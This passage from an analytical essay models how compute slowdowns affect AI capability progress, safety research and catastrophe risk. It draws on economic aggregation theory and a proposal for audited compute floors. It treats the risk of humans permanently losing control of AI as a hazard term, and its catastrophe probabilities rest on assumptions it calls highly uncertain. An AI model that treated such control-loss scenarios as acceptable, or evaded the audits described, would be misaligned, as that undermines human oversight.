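The new version is also an approximation, because it treats all training as one continuous run, while companies sometimes start again from scratch. If a new method requires a fresh start, the company in the example needs several years at 10 units a year to get back to 100, so the real slowdown would be greater. But some improvements, such as better tools for an AI agent, work on a finished model with little or no retraining, and these would move the answer from 114 towards 220.

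### A tenfold cut in research compute

The developers used this version to estimate the effect of a large research cut, slowdown (b). They compared two cases in which a company's compute and labour stop growing when it reaches some level of capability. In the second case, research compute also falls by 90%, and experiments, AI researchers and final training runs all lose the same proportion of their compute.

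In the median simulation, the company with a tenth of the compute takes about 6 times as long to reach the next milestone as it would under a freeze, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5x to 8x. If a freeze alone would stretch one year of business-as-usual progress to two years, the tenfold cut would stretch it to about twelve.

Cutting compute tenfold initially makes progress ten times slower, because the growth rate of effective compute, $TS/Z$, is proportional to $T$. Software efficiency is less affected, because running a tenth of the experiments reduces research effort only by a factor of about 2.5. Software efficiency therefore keeps improving while effective compute hardly grows, so $S/Z$ rises and growth partly recovers.

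To find where it settles, compare the two companies when they have the same effective compute, which may be years apart. The company with less compute needs better methods to reach that level. Let $s$ be its software efficiency divided by the other company's, and let $n$ be the slowdown. Since the two have the same $Z$, the training equation gives

$$n = \frac{10}{s}$$

Software gives a second equation. Let $\lambda$ be the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, so that the cut reduces research effort by a factor of $10^{\lambda}$. The company has also used up more of the easy ideas, which slows its software progress by a further factor of $s^{\beta}$. Once growth has settled, effective compute grows at the same multiple of the software growth rate in both companies, so software progress is slower by the same factor $n$:

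$$n = 10^{\lambda}s^{\beta}$$

Combining the two equations gives

$$s = 10^{(1-\lambda)/(1+\beta)}, \qquad n = 10^{(\lambda+\beta)/(1+\beta)}$$

A 2.5x effect from ten times the compute means $\lambda$ is about 0.4. If $\beta$ is 1, the company needs methods twice as efficient as the other company's to reach the same capability, and progress is 5 times slower. If $\beta$ is 2, its methods are only 1.6 times as efficient, and progress is 6.3 times slower.

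The formula also gives sensible results at the extremes. The slowdown approaches the full 10x when ideas get harder to find extremely quickly, because better methods then can't compensate for missing chips. It falls to $10^{\lambda}$, the effect of lost research effort alone, when ideas hardly get harder to find.

| Slowdown from a tenfold cut | $\beta$ = 0.3 | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 2 | $\beta$ = 5 |
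|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ = 0.2 | 2.4x | 4.0x | 5.4x | 7.4x |
| $\lambda$ = 0.4 | 3.5x | 5.0x | 6.3x | 7.9x |
| $\lambda$ = 0.6 | 4.9x | 6.3x | 7.4x | 8.6x |

The middle row covers almost the same range as the simulations. This fits the developers' explanation that most of their uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, which affects their estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues used 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$. With a $\lambda$ of 0.4, that implies a $\beta$ of 0.42 and a slowdown of 3.8x, near the bottom of the interval.

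Timing matters much less for the tenfold cut than for a freeze. With the developers' median settings, the slowdown is between 5.2x and about 6x, regardless of how capable the AI is when the cut happens. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median estimate falls to about 5x. Timing matters less because the cut removes compute the company is already using, while a freeze removes only future growth, whose value depends heavily on how close the company is to the milestone.

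### Cutting training or experiments alone

With equal cuts, the developers could have used one total for research compute and reached the same result. Separating the uses matters when a rule affects one more than another. If training compute falls by a factor of $p$ and experiment compute by a factor of $q$, the same derivation gives

$$n = p^{\beta/(1+\beta)}\,q^{\lambda/(1+\beta)}$$

Suppose a company splits 100 units of research compute equally between training and experiments, with $\lambda$ at 0.4 and $\beta$ at 1. Cutting either one tenfold leaves 55 units in total, but progress becomes 3.2 times slower if the cut is to training and only 1.6 times slower if it is to experiments. An aggregate model would predict the same slowdown in both cases.

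The gap comes partly from the assumption that cutting experiments tenfold reduces research effort by a factor of only 2.5. A training cut slows growth immediately, while an experiment cut starts to matter only as the company falls behind on methods. Over a few months, losing experiments might therefore make hardly any difference to the company's best model.

There is some basis for assuming equal cuts. In these equations, the best long-run ratio of training to experiment compute is $\beta$ to $\lambda$, whatever the total, so a company already at that ratio would keep it after losing nine-tenths of its chips. With the values above, though, the company would put 71 percent of its compute into training, whereas Denain and Wu found that exploration took more of the research budget than final training runs.

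One explanation is that $\beta$ is lower than 0.4, in which case a tenfold cut would slow progress by less than 3.7x. Another is that much of what Denain and Wu count as exploration, such as generating training data, isn't a search for better methods. Companies may also divide their compute inefficiently, so a cut could push them towards a better split and slow progress less than the formula implies.

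The formula also assumes that $\lambda$ stays constant over a tenfold change in compute. The developers doubt this is true today, while human labour still matters a lot, but they expect it to hold better once AI does most of the research and experiment compute is the main constraint. The formula ignores the loss of AI researchers too, which they consider minor for the same reason.

The estimate covers only experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. It leaves out safety research and customers, so it gives the length of the delay but not what happens to the other nine-tenths of the compute.

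## The case for giving safety research and customers their own shares

Whether a company moves chips from capability research to safety research or to serving customers may affect how dangerous its next AI system is. A model of compute investment can compare these two choices only if it treats them as separate uses of compute. The modeler must then assume how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which is much harder to measure than capability.

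### Racing developers and the price of compute

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers racing to build a powerful new AI system. Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the developers' combined performance. The winner gets a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, which harms every developer even if only one was careless.

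Performance, $p$, and safety, $s$, depend on the compute a developer gives to each, $X_p$ and $X_s$:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

$A$ and $B$ are constants. Safety is the odds against this developer causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 10 percent chance of a disaster. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the elasticities of safety and performance with respect to the compute spent on each. Performance appears in the equation for safety because more capable systems may be harder to make safe. A 1 percent rise in performance lowers the odds against a disaster by about $\theta$ percent.

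Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer uses four times as much for each purpose. The odds against a disaster change by a factor of

$$4^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$$

Cheaper compute therefore raises safety only if $\alpha$ is greater than $\theta\beta$, meaning that the extra safety compute does more good than the extra performance does harm.

Jensen and colleagues illustrate this with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5, so the turning point is at $\theta = 1$. If the odds of avoiding disaster start at 9 to 1 and $\theta$ is 0.5, quadrupling both kinds of compute raises the odds to 12.7 to 1 and lowers the chance of disaster from 10 to 7.3 percent. If $\theta$ is 2, the same increase in compute halves the odds to 4.5 to 1 and raises the chance of disaster to 18 percent. Keeping the odds at 9 to 1 would then require sixteen times the safety compute for four times the performance compute.

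A slowdown that makes compute scarcer for everyone has the opposite effect. If developers had to cut the compute for both uses to a quarter, the chance of disaster would rise from 10 to 13.6 percent in the first example and fall to 5.3 percent in the second. So a slowdown that doesn't change the split could make AI less safe, but only if more capable systems are fairly easy to make safe.

Developers can also change the split when the price changes. Jensen and colleagues allowed for this by searching numerically for an equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing its plans. With identical developers, the same condition determined whether safety rose or fell. They checked this at many parameter values but didn't prove it. (The paper's introduction states the condition the wrong way round, although its equations are right.)

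When developers differ, the effect of compute on safety depends on who gets it. Very cheap compute for one developer makes AI safer, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A modest subsidy can make AI less safe if rivals cut corners to keep up. A slowdown that affects some companies more than others could therefore change safety by widening or narrowing the gap between them.

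There is little evidence on the value of $\theta$. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, but that is weak evidence about much more capable systems. Their model also has no passage of time. Developers all choose once, simultaneously, so a slowdown can't give safety researchers longer to work. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen doubts that changing prices alone is a promising way to improve safety and suggests attaching conditions, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit.

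### Floors for customers and published safety research

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed requiring frontier companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. This would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares.

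A company could get around the customer floor by selling access to an outside firm, having the firm use it to generate training data, and buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customers' data or on records of how customers use their models.

The safety floor is harder to enforce because a company knows much more about its research than a regulator does, and some research serves both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful. Under the proposal, auditors would check that the company has published the work, so they wouldn't have to decide whether it counts as safety research. A company that counted capability research towards the floor would pay for all the compute and share the benefits with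 its competitors.

However, a company might keep its best methods out of experiments it has to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would start with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if companies spent all of it on capability. It would adjust the secrecy rules until the floor produced safety progress without too much capability progress, then raise the floor to 25 percent. It also considers an alternative in which safety research stays private and auditors estimate how much its findings would improve the company's models.

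When the AI Futures Project modelled the two floors, it assumed that safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, giving capability research the equivalent of 10 percent. The floors would begin when companies reach the Automated Coder, though the Project wants to pilot a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent sooner. Similarly, the Institute for Progress would encourage companies to move resources only if automated AI research passed a risk threshold.

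The AI Futures Project sees a serious weakness in its own proposal, which is that fixed shares gain most of their extra time while AI capabilities are still fairly low. It would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. It would prefer a cap on each company's risk, but that depends on assessors who can estimate the risk well and resist pressure from companies and governments.

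### Time, safety knowledge and two kinds of risk

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models capability research, safety research and customers together over time. The model starts when a company has the Automated Coder and ends when the company's AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. As in Gan's earlier paper, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent, and total compute doubles every six months.

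The equation for the pace of research is also the same. Research speed rises with the square root of the compute used, so compute growth alone doubles research speed every 12 months. Better AI models increase it another tenfold over the whole period.

To find out how much a smaller research share delays completion, Gan adds up research effort over time. A slowed company passes through the same levels of capability as a company at full speed, so it needs the same total effort, leaving aside the help from improving models, which is the same at each level. If $m$ is its research speed relative to full speed with the same total compute, the number of months to completion, $T$, satisfies

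$$m\,(2^{T/12}-1) = 2^{18/12}-1 \approx 1.83$$

Halving the research share makes $m$ equal to $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. Completion then takes 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. If compute didn't grow, the company would take 1.41 times as long to reach every level, and the delay would be 7.5 months. Compute growth shortens the delay because the slowed company has more chips by the time it reaches the later levels.

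The same equation gives a rough estimate of the effect of the AI Futures Project's floors. If capability research has the equivalent of 10 percent of compute, completion takes about 28 months, a delay of about ten months. Research starts at 45 percent of the pace a full-speed company would have at the same level of capability and ends at 80 percent. More than four fifths of the delay comes in the first 30 percent of the capability range, which supports the AI Futures Project's criticism of fixed shares.

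Gan's model of danger has three parts:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

The hazard, $\lambda$, is the monthly rate at which humans lose control of AI for good, if they haven't already. The term $h(F)$ is the risk per month at capability $F$, which exists because any model in use has repeated chances to cause harm. The term $k(F)$ is the risk per step, the danger of training a more capable model, however long the training takes. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of risk.

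Suppose that, with current safety knowledge, crossing a stretch of capability carries a risk of 2 percent per month plus 2 percent for the step itself. The total risk is about 4 percent if the crossing takes one month and about 6 percent if it takes two, so slower progress is more dangerous if safety knowledge doesn't improve. But with 5 percent of compute, Gan's safety researchers learn enough to halve these risks every eight months. If the company reached this stretch eight months later, crossing it in two months would carry a risk of only about 3 percent.

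The cumulative hazard, $H$, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. At full speed $H$ is 1.39, which gives a probability of 75 percent. Gan assumes that three quarters of this hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range. Research speeds up so much that a company at full speed enters that half only after 15 months, so most of the danger is in the last three months.

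### Who should give up compute for safety

Extra compute for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two by how much each reduces the services customers receive, measured by an index equal to the square root of model quality times the compute that serves them. A regulator wants to reduce the probability of catastrophe as much as possible, but may take away no more than 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received over the 18 months.

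If customers pay the whole cost at a constant rate, this budget raises the share for safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent and leaves customers with 35.2 percent. From there, Gan considers where to find one more percentage point:

| Source of the extra point | Fall in cumulative hazard | Units of service lost | Hazard removed per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
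| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed compute | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the percentage point of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard, because it gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. It also delays completion by about three days. How much the delay hurts customers depends on how much compute they will get afterwards.

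In this model, capability research stops at completion, which frees half of the company's compute. If customers can use all of it, their share jumps from 35.2 to 95 percent. Delaying completion by even a few days then loses them a lot of compute, so taking compute for safety research from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research. If customers can't use the freed compute, for example because the data centres suit training better than serving customers, their share only returns to 45 percent, and taking the compute from capability research does less harm.

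Capability research should give up compute too if customers get less than 63.5 percent of compute after completion. At exactly 63.5 percent, completion multiplies customers' services by $\sqrt{0.635/0.352} \approx 1.34$, and taking compute from customers or from capability research removes the same amount of hazard for each unit of service lost.

This threshold depends on several uncertain numbers. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, it should give some up regardless of how much customers can use later, because losing one percentage point slows it less. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that the company may be in this position. If capability research starts with less than 42 percent, the compute should always come from customers' share. The first result also holds if the elasticity of research speed is below 0.31 instead of Gan's 0.5,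 and the second holds if it is above 0.85.

The choice of a square root for the value of services matters even more. If Gan uses a fourth root instead, so that the value of extra compute to customers falls faster, the threshold rises to 240 percent. No share can be that high, so capability research should always contribute. Short-run estimates of how demand for language models responds to price imply that the value of extra compute falls faster still. Customers may respond more in the long run, but this evidence favours taking compute from capability research.

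The answer also depends on how productive safety research is. If it is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research removes less hazard than taking compute from customers, because slowing keeps the company at each dangerous level for longer while it learns little. The compute should then come from customers, even if they can't use any of the freed compute.

### How far the risk falls

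If a constant 14.8 percent of compute goes to safety research, the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. It falls to 51 percent if the regulator can change the shares as capability rises. In that case, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and drops to 5 percent halfway up the capability range. If the probability starts at 25 percent instead of 75, it falls to 16 percent with a constant share and to 14 percent with more safety research early on.

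Early safety research is useful because the knowledge it produces reduces all later hazard. Customers also lose less from it while models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. But the word "early" is misleading, because the share for safety research reaches its minimum around month 15, just as the most dangerous three months begin.

That timing is hard to accept as advice. In this model, compute for safety research only adds to knowledge, which leaves out the compute a company might need to monitor its most capable systems while they run. Safety learning again depends only on the share of compute, so using a third of the chips produces as much learning in the first month as in the last, when there are eight times as many chips. If more chips meant more learning, the case for doing safety research early would be weaker.

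In the baseline, better models make capability research ten times as productive over the 18 months but don't help safety research at all. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive before it could make sense to shift it later relative to serving customers. The AI Futures Project expects more capable AI to help with alignment, which is one of its reasons for wanting to slow down late. So the right time for safety compute depends on whether AI speeds up safety research nearly as much as capability research.

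At this budget, also letting the regulator slow capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point, to 50 percent. The difference grows when customers can give up more. With a budget of 69 percent of their services, moving compute from customers to early safety research leaves the probability at 30 percent. Slowing capability research as well lowers it to 21 percent, even if customers can use all the compute this frees.

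The AI Futures Project's floors go much further in the same direction. They take compute only from capability research and give customers more than they had. In Gan's equations, 25 percent for safety research and the ten-month delay reduce the probability of catastrophe to about 19 percent. The 51 percent is therefore due more to a small budget than to a limit on what safety research can do. Customers are still worse off, because they wait ten months longer for the finished system and the compute it frees. By Gan's index, they lose nearly twice the services they would have received in the whole 18 months if they could have used all that compute.

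Gan also tests 13 versions of how safety research might work, with a regulator who has to choose constant shares without knowing which version is true. At the 11.5 percent budget, not knowing raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points if safety research doesn't advance capability, but by as much as 5.9 points if it does, because the regulator could have chosen more safety research. On these figures, it is more useful to learn how much safety research helps capability than how productive it is, which adds to the case for the AI Futures Project's audits.

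### What the risk figures rest on

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an example in the AI Futures Project's proposal, whose authors say they are highly uncertain. They also estimated that a well-run cap on risk might reduce the 75 percent to around 40. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and works backwards to find how productive safety research must be. The model therefore assumes that a year of safety research greatly reduces the risk. Under this assumption, the best customer-funded plan leaves the probability at 51 percent. It would leave it at 58 percent if the pause reduced the probability only to 50, and at 43 percent if the pause reduced it to 30.

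The baseline also assumes that danger ends at completion, because a highly capable AI still under human control can help keep its successors safe. If the monthly risk instead continues at its final level and falls only as safety knowledge grows, a constant 14.5 percent share for safety research leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent. Continuing danger raises the threshold for who should pay only from 63.5 to 66 percent, and changing the starting probability doesn't affect it.

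The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026, and nobody appears to have replicated it yet. Gan used Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and checked the output himself. The model covers the regulation of one company and represents its rivals with a 12-month limit on delay.

As in the earlier paper, total compute follows the same path whatever the regulator does, even if customers can't use the freed chips. Gan argues that this matters little over two and a half years because companies order most of their compute well in advance. Over a longer slowdown, safety research might get a share of a smaller total.

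## When a single total gives the right answer

Suppose a company divides 100 units of compute as Gan assumes, with 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. Suppose also that research speed and the pace of safety learning each rise with the square root of the compute they get. (Gan's own equation for safety learning is flatter.) The company then halves its compute for capability research, which slows that research to 0.71 of its former pace. What happens to safety research depends on the other chips:

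| Case | Compute for capability, safety, customers | Chips installed | Pace of capability research | Pace of safety learning | Pace implied by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Halve every use | 25, 2.5, 22.5 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2. Give the freed 25 units to safety | 25, 30, 45 | 100 | 0.71 | 2.45 | 1 |
| 3. Give them to customers | 25, 5, 70 | 100 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Leave them idle | 25, 5, 45 | 100 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

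The last column shows the pace of both kinds of research in a model that uses only the total. The model is exactly right when the company halves everything. In cases 2 and 3 it predicts no change, although capability research has slowed by 29 percent and safety learning may have more than doubled. Case 4 starts out the same, but a company with idle chips has less reason to buy new ones, so later investment falls.

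Choosing a different total changes the errors but doesn't eliminate them. If the model counts only the chips in use, case 4 has 75 units and both kinds of research run at 0.87, which is too fast for capability and too slow for safety. If it counts only research compute, case 2 still has 55 units, so the model still shows no change, while case 3 falls to 30 units, which gives 0.74 for both kinds of research. That rate is nearly right for capability but wrong for safety.

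Economists faced this problem long before AI, when they tried to add lathes, lorries and buildings into one quantity called capital. They found several conditions under which a total gives the right answer, and slowdowns violate some of these conditions more than others.

### Parts that move together

The simplest condition is that each use of compute keeps a fixed share of the total. If safety research always gets a tenth as much compute as capability research, each is a constant multiple of the total, and a model can use the total in place of either. This holds for any production function. Case 1 satisfies the condition, and so does a compute freeze that leaves the shares unchanged. If the company's chips would otherwise have doubled in six months, after six months of a freeze every use has half the compute it would have had.

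For training and experiments, Whitfill and colleagues worked out the error that arises when the proportions change. Write $s_C$ and $s_E$ for the shares of research compute that go to training and experiments, and $g_C$ and $g_E$ for their growth rates. The exact growth rate of effective compute is then

$$\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_R + \left(s_E-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,s_C\right)(g_C-g_E)$$

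The first part is the rule based on total research compute, and the second is what that rule leaves out. The second part is zero if training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, or if the company divides its compute in proportion to the returns. With the paper's value of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, the proportional split is 51 percent for training and 49 percent for experiments. At that split, moving a little compute from one to the other doesn't affect growth, so only the total matters.

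Whitfill and colleagues consider both conditions plausible. But a slowdown aimed at training breaks the equal-growth condition by design, and the condition on shares is hard to reconcile with their assumption, made elsewhere in the paper to test what happens if returns diminish, that training takes only a tenth of the total. If that share is right and a regulation stops the growth of training compute while experiment compute still doubles twice a year, total research compute grows by 1.8 doublings a year at first. The simple rule then predicts 3.5 doublings of effective compute a year, while the exact equation gives 1.9.

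If the split starts even, the simple rule is almost exact on the first day, but it becomes less accurate as experiments grow to 80 percent of the total by the end of the year. Over the whole year, the rule gives about 2.6 doublings, again compared with 1.9.

### Prices that move together

A total can also work when proportions change, as long as relative prices stay fixed. The economist John Hicks showed that if the prices of several goods always rise and fall by the same percentage, the goods can be treated as a single good. Diewert (1980), in *Aggregation Problems in the Measurement of Capital*, proves a version of this result, known as the composite commodity theorem, for profit-maximising companies. A company facing fixed price ratios picks the best mix for whatever it spends, so an outsider can use total spending without knowing the mix.

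Inside an AI company, an hour on a given chip costs the same whether a training team or a safety team uses it. So as long as managers can divide the chips as they like, total compute is enough to predict the best result the company can achieve by its own standards. But the theorem doesn't show that total compute predicts safety research, because a company with fewer chips might cut safety first to protect its customers, or do the reverse.

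A compute freeze passes Hicks's test because it makes chip time scarcer for all uses equally. A ban on training and a minimum compute allocation for safety research both fail it, because each works like a higher price on chip time for capability research alone.

Hicks's condition doesn't have to hold exactly. In Diewert's analysis, if price ratios vary randomly around fixed values, the error becomes a constant that a statistical estimate absorbs. A lasting shift in the ratios, such as a slowdown that applies to only one use of compute, is more serious because it changes the relationship being estimated.

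Whether a single total works also depends on the length of the forecast. Brown (1980), in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, points out that two prices can share a long-run trend while moving apart over shorter periods, in which case a total suits only long-run questions. By the same reasoning, total compute might work well for a forecast to 2035 but badly for analyzing an 18-month pause.

The condition is less likely to hold for the things a company buys than for the uses it puts them to. *Price effects on compound commodities* (Minagawa et al., 2019) argues that a change in a cost that goods share often changes their prices by different percentages. Suppose an hour on an old chip costs $1 and an hour on a new one costs $4. If more expensive electricity adds 50 cents to each, an hour on the new chip goes from four times the price of an hour on the old one to three times. The company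 might then retire old chips sooner, which a model with one price for compute would miss.

Some compute also belongs in two groups, such as the compute used to run AI research agents, which is both inference and research. Lewbel's *Relaxing Hicks-Leontief price aggregation by allowing overlapping groups of goods* extends the theorem to goods that appear in more than one group, with much weaker restrictions on prices. That would help account for the compute agents use, but it would not help with a rule that forbids one of the uses.

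### Inputs with a steady exchange rate

Another condition, separability, comes from the economist Wassily Leontief and restricts technology instead of prices. It requires that the rate at which two inputs can replace each other doesn't depend on anything outside the pair. In Brown's example, a factory has ten workers and two kinds of machine. Three machines of the first kind and one of the second produce 100 units, and so do two of the first and three of the second. If the two combinations still produce equal output with twenty workers, say 200 units each, the condition holds for them, and one number can represent the factory's machines.

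Robert Solow, another economist, thought this would seldom be even approximately true, but he gave an example where it is. If a factory uses two kinds of generator only for electricity, their generating capacity is all that matters. Chips are often like this. If one new chip does the work of three old ones in every task and with any number of researchers, a company can count it as three old chips. Adding up FLOP is one way to do this.

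Training and experiments are a less clear case. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, they do have a steady exchange rate, but the right index isn't a sum. Once software progress has settled, effective compute is proportional to

$$C\,E^{\lambda/\beta}$$

which falls to zero if either input does, however large the other is. Adding human researchers in the way that Whitfill and colleagues do doesn't disturb the exchange rate. In the AI Futures Model it does, because a company with many AI coders is shorter of experiment compute than a company with few. A unit of experiment compute is then worth more training compute than before, so any single number for research compute would need new weights as AI takes over more of the coding.

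It is hard to find an exchange rate between capability and safety research because they produce different things. No number of chips given to the safety team will restore the pace of capability research. A modeler could combine the two teams' results into a single measure, such as the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. But in Gan's equations, the benefit of extra safety knowledge depends on how dangerous the current models are, so the exchange rate would change with every new level of capability.

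A modeler who wants only an approximate total generally still can't ignore separability. *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions* (Fisher, 1969) shows that the condition must hold at least approximately, unless the production functions behave more and more irregularly as the approximation improves. Hicks's condition differs in that small violations of it do limited harm.

### Adding up different companies' chips

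World totals such as the one in *GATE* have a further problem, because the chips belong to different companies. Franklin Fisher studied this problem for capital in general. In his model, equipment and methods cannot move between firms, while workers go wherever they add most to output. If doubling all of a firm's inputs doubles its output, a total for capital exists only when each firm's equipment is equivalent to a fixed multiple of every other firm's. In Brown's classroom illustration, the sound system would have to count as, say, three times as many desks. Fisher calls the conditions "quite restrictive" in *On the Simultaneous Existence of Full and Partial Capital Aggregates* (1981).

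Chips that differ only in speed pass this test. But if one company's chips are three times as fast as another's at training and no faster at answering customers, each counts as three of the other company's chips for training and only one for answering customers. The world total then depends on how people plan to use the chips.

Fisher also argued that a production function should describe the most that an economy can produce from its inputs, so it assumes that nobody wastes them. A total does so badly in case 4 because this assumption fails there, and the total still counts idle chips that produce nothing.

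A good fit to past data doesn't show that a total is safe to use. Brown describes an experiment in which Fisher, Solow and a colleague, Kearl, simulated firms that violated the conditions, then fitted an aggregate production function to the data. One common type of function predicted wages well whenever labour's share of income stayed roughly constant. The close match between total research compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025 may likewise last only as long as companies keep dividing their compute in the same way.

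Totals can also make an industry look more flexible than any company in it. The economist Hendrik Houthakker imagined firms that each need labour and capital in fixed proportions. If the firms' efficiency follows a particular statistical pattern, the whole industry behaves as if it could swap labour and capital quite freely, because the least efficient firms shut down or reopen as wages change. Similarly, an elasticity of substitution measured across the AI industry could overstate how easily a single laboratory can replace one input with another during a pause. Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, also treat an aggregate production function as the result of trade among many different producers, so a rule that reorganises those producers can change the function.

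These problems were part of a long dispute between economists at Cambridge in England and Cambridge, Massachusetts, which Cohen and Harcourt (2003) recount in *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* In the 1950s, Joan Robinson complained that students learn to write $K$ for capital without asking what units it is in. Different machines have no common physical unit, so economists add up their money values, but those values depend on the interest rate, which economists were trying to explain by the quantity of capital. Paul Samuelson, on the American side, gave the example of two ways of making champagne. One takes 7 units of labour two periods before the champagne is ready. The other takes 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. The first is cheaper at interest rates below 50 percent, the second between 50 and 100 percent, and the first again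 above 100 percent, so neither method is simply the one that uses more capital. By 1966 he accepted that more capital doesn't always mean a lower interest rate. A money total for compute also depends on the interest rate. A chip that earns $10,000 a year for four years is worth about $35,500 at an interest rate of 5 percent and $28,500 at 15 percent, although it performs the same operations.

Correcting for inflation removes only part of this effect. Brown shows that a general price index correctly adjusts an industry's capital only if the industry buys the mix of equipment the index assumes. Suppose chips are 70 percent of a company's capital but 50 percent of the index, and chip prices fall by 20 percent. The company's capital loses 14 percent of its value, while the index falls by 10 percent. The corrected figure then shows the company losing over 4 percent of its capital, even though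 it still has all the same equipment. Counting operations avoids this error for chips but leaves out buildings and power.

A single total for compute works well while a company divides its chip time in steady proportions. Problems arise mostly when a slowdown changes those proportions. *Aggregation in Production Functions* (Felipe and Fisher, 2003) calls the problems of aggregation "insurmountable", but that seems too strong for compute, because chip time is far more uniform than a mix of lathes and lorries.

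### The four slowdowns compared

The table below applies the same reasoning to the four kinds of slowdown. Each entry compares a company with where it would have been at the same date without the slowdown. In the aggregate model, safety research keeps the same share of the total, and investment changes in proportion to the total.

| Slowdown | Model | Capability research | Safety research | Later investment |
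|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Compute freeze | Aggregate | Slower | Slower | Only replaces old chips |
| | Disaggregated | Slower | Slower, unless its share rises enough | Only replaces old chips |
| (b) Research cut | Aggregate | No change | No change | No change |
| | Disaggregated | Slower | Slower | Lower if chips sit idle; may hold up if customers use them |
| (c) Reallocation | Aggregate | No change | No change | No change |
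| | Disaggregated | Slower | Faster if it gets the chips; no change if customers do | Lower if the new uses earn too little |
| (d) Pause | Aggregate | No change | No change | No change |
| | Disaggregated | Stops, then may restart faster | Faster, unchanged or slower | Lower if investors doubt the restart |

The two models give the same answer only for the freeze. A model based on total research compute would also predict the right direction for both kinds of research under the research cut, because that cut doesn't change the proportions within research. Separating training from experiments would change the size of the effects in the capability column but not their direction.

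The investment column is the least reliable, because most of the models take the path of compute as given. *GATE* doesn't, but its planner's decisions are a poor guide to those of a company that has to persuade investors.

The disaggregated rows contain many conditions. Whether those conditions hold depends on four questions of fact, which adding more categories to a model won't answer.

Cases 2 and 3 depend on whether compute can move from one use to another. The faster safety learning in case 2 assumes that all 25 freed units can be used for safety research. If only half of them can, safety research has 17.5 units and its pace is 1.87 instead of 2.45. If none can, and customers can't use them either, cases 2 and 3 both become case 4.

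Even chips that move easily may not be replaced when they wear out, so it also matters whether slower training reduces investment. At the 30 percent annual loss in *GATE*, a company has to order 30 units a year to maintain 100. If it needs only 75, it can order 5 in the next year and 22.5 in each later year. A 25 percent fall in use therefore cuts the first year's orders by 83 percent. The effect on safety research would come later. With 5 percent of 75 units, its pace is 0.87, even though nobody set out to cut it. In case 2, safety research has 30 percent of the compute, so the total would have to fall by five sixths before safety research had fewer chips than it started with.

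The capability column depends on how heavily software progress relies on experiments. With the values used earlier for the AI Futures Model ($\lambda$ of 0.4 and $\beta$ of 1), halving training compute alone eventually slows progress to 0.71 of its former pace, and halving experiment compute alone slows it to 0.87. If research effort rose in full proportion to experiment compute, both cuts would have the same effect. If research effort hardly depended on experiments, a company could lose most of them and still make progress, and a freeze would slow software progress much less.

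It remains uncertain whether safety research can progress while the frontier is not advancing. The square-root rule assumes that it can, since safety learning depends only on the compute that safety researchers have. If their learning is also proportional to the pace at which new models arrive, the gain in case 2 shrinks from 2.45 to 1.73, and in case 3, where safety research keeps all its chips, its pace falls to 0.71. Under this assumption, safety researchers would learn nothing during a complete pause, no matter how many chips they received.

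## Whether compute can move from one use to another

When a company stops a training run, it can use the freed chips elsewhere only if they suit the new job and the people doing that job have enough work for them. How much compute would have to move depends on how the company already divides it.

### How companies divide their compute

Most published figures are shares of spending, and they don't all cover the same things. Gan cites Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024, but only about half in 2025. These figures combine experiments with final training runs.

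For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025. The reports also gave revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 percent, so serving customers would have cost the remaining 60 percent, or $2.7 billion. On those figures, research took about 60 percent of the compute.

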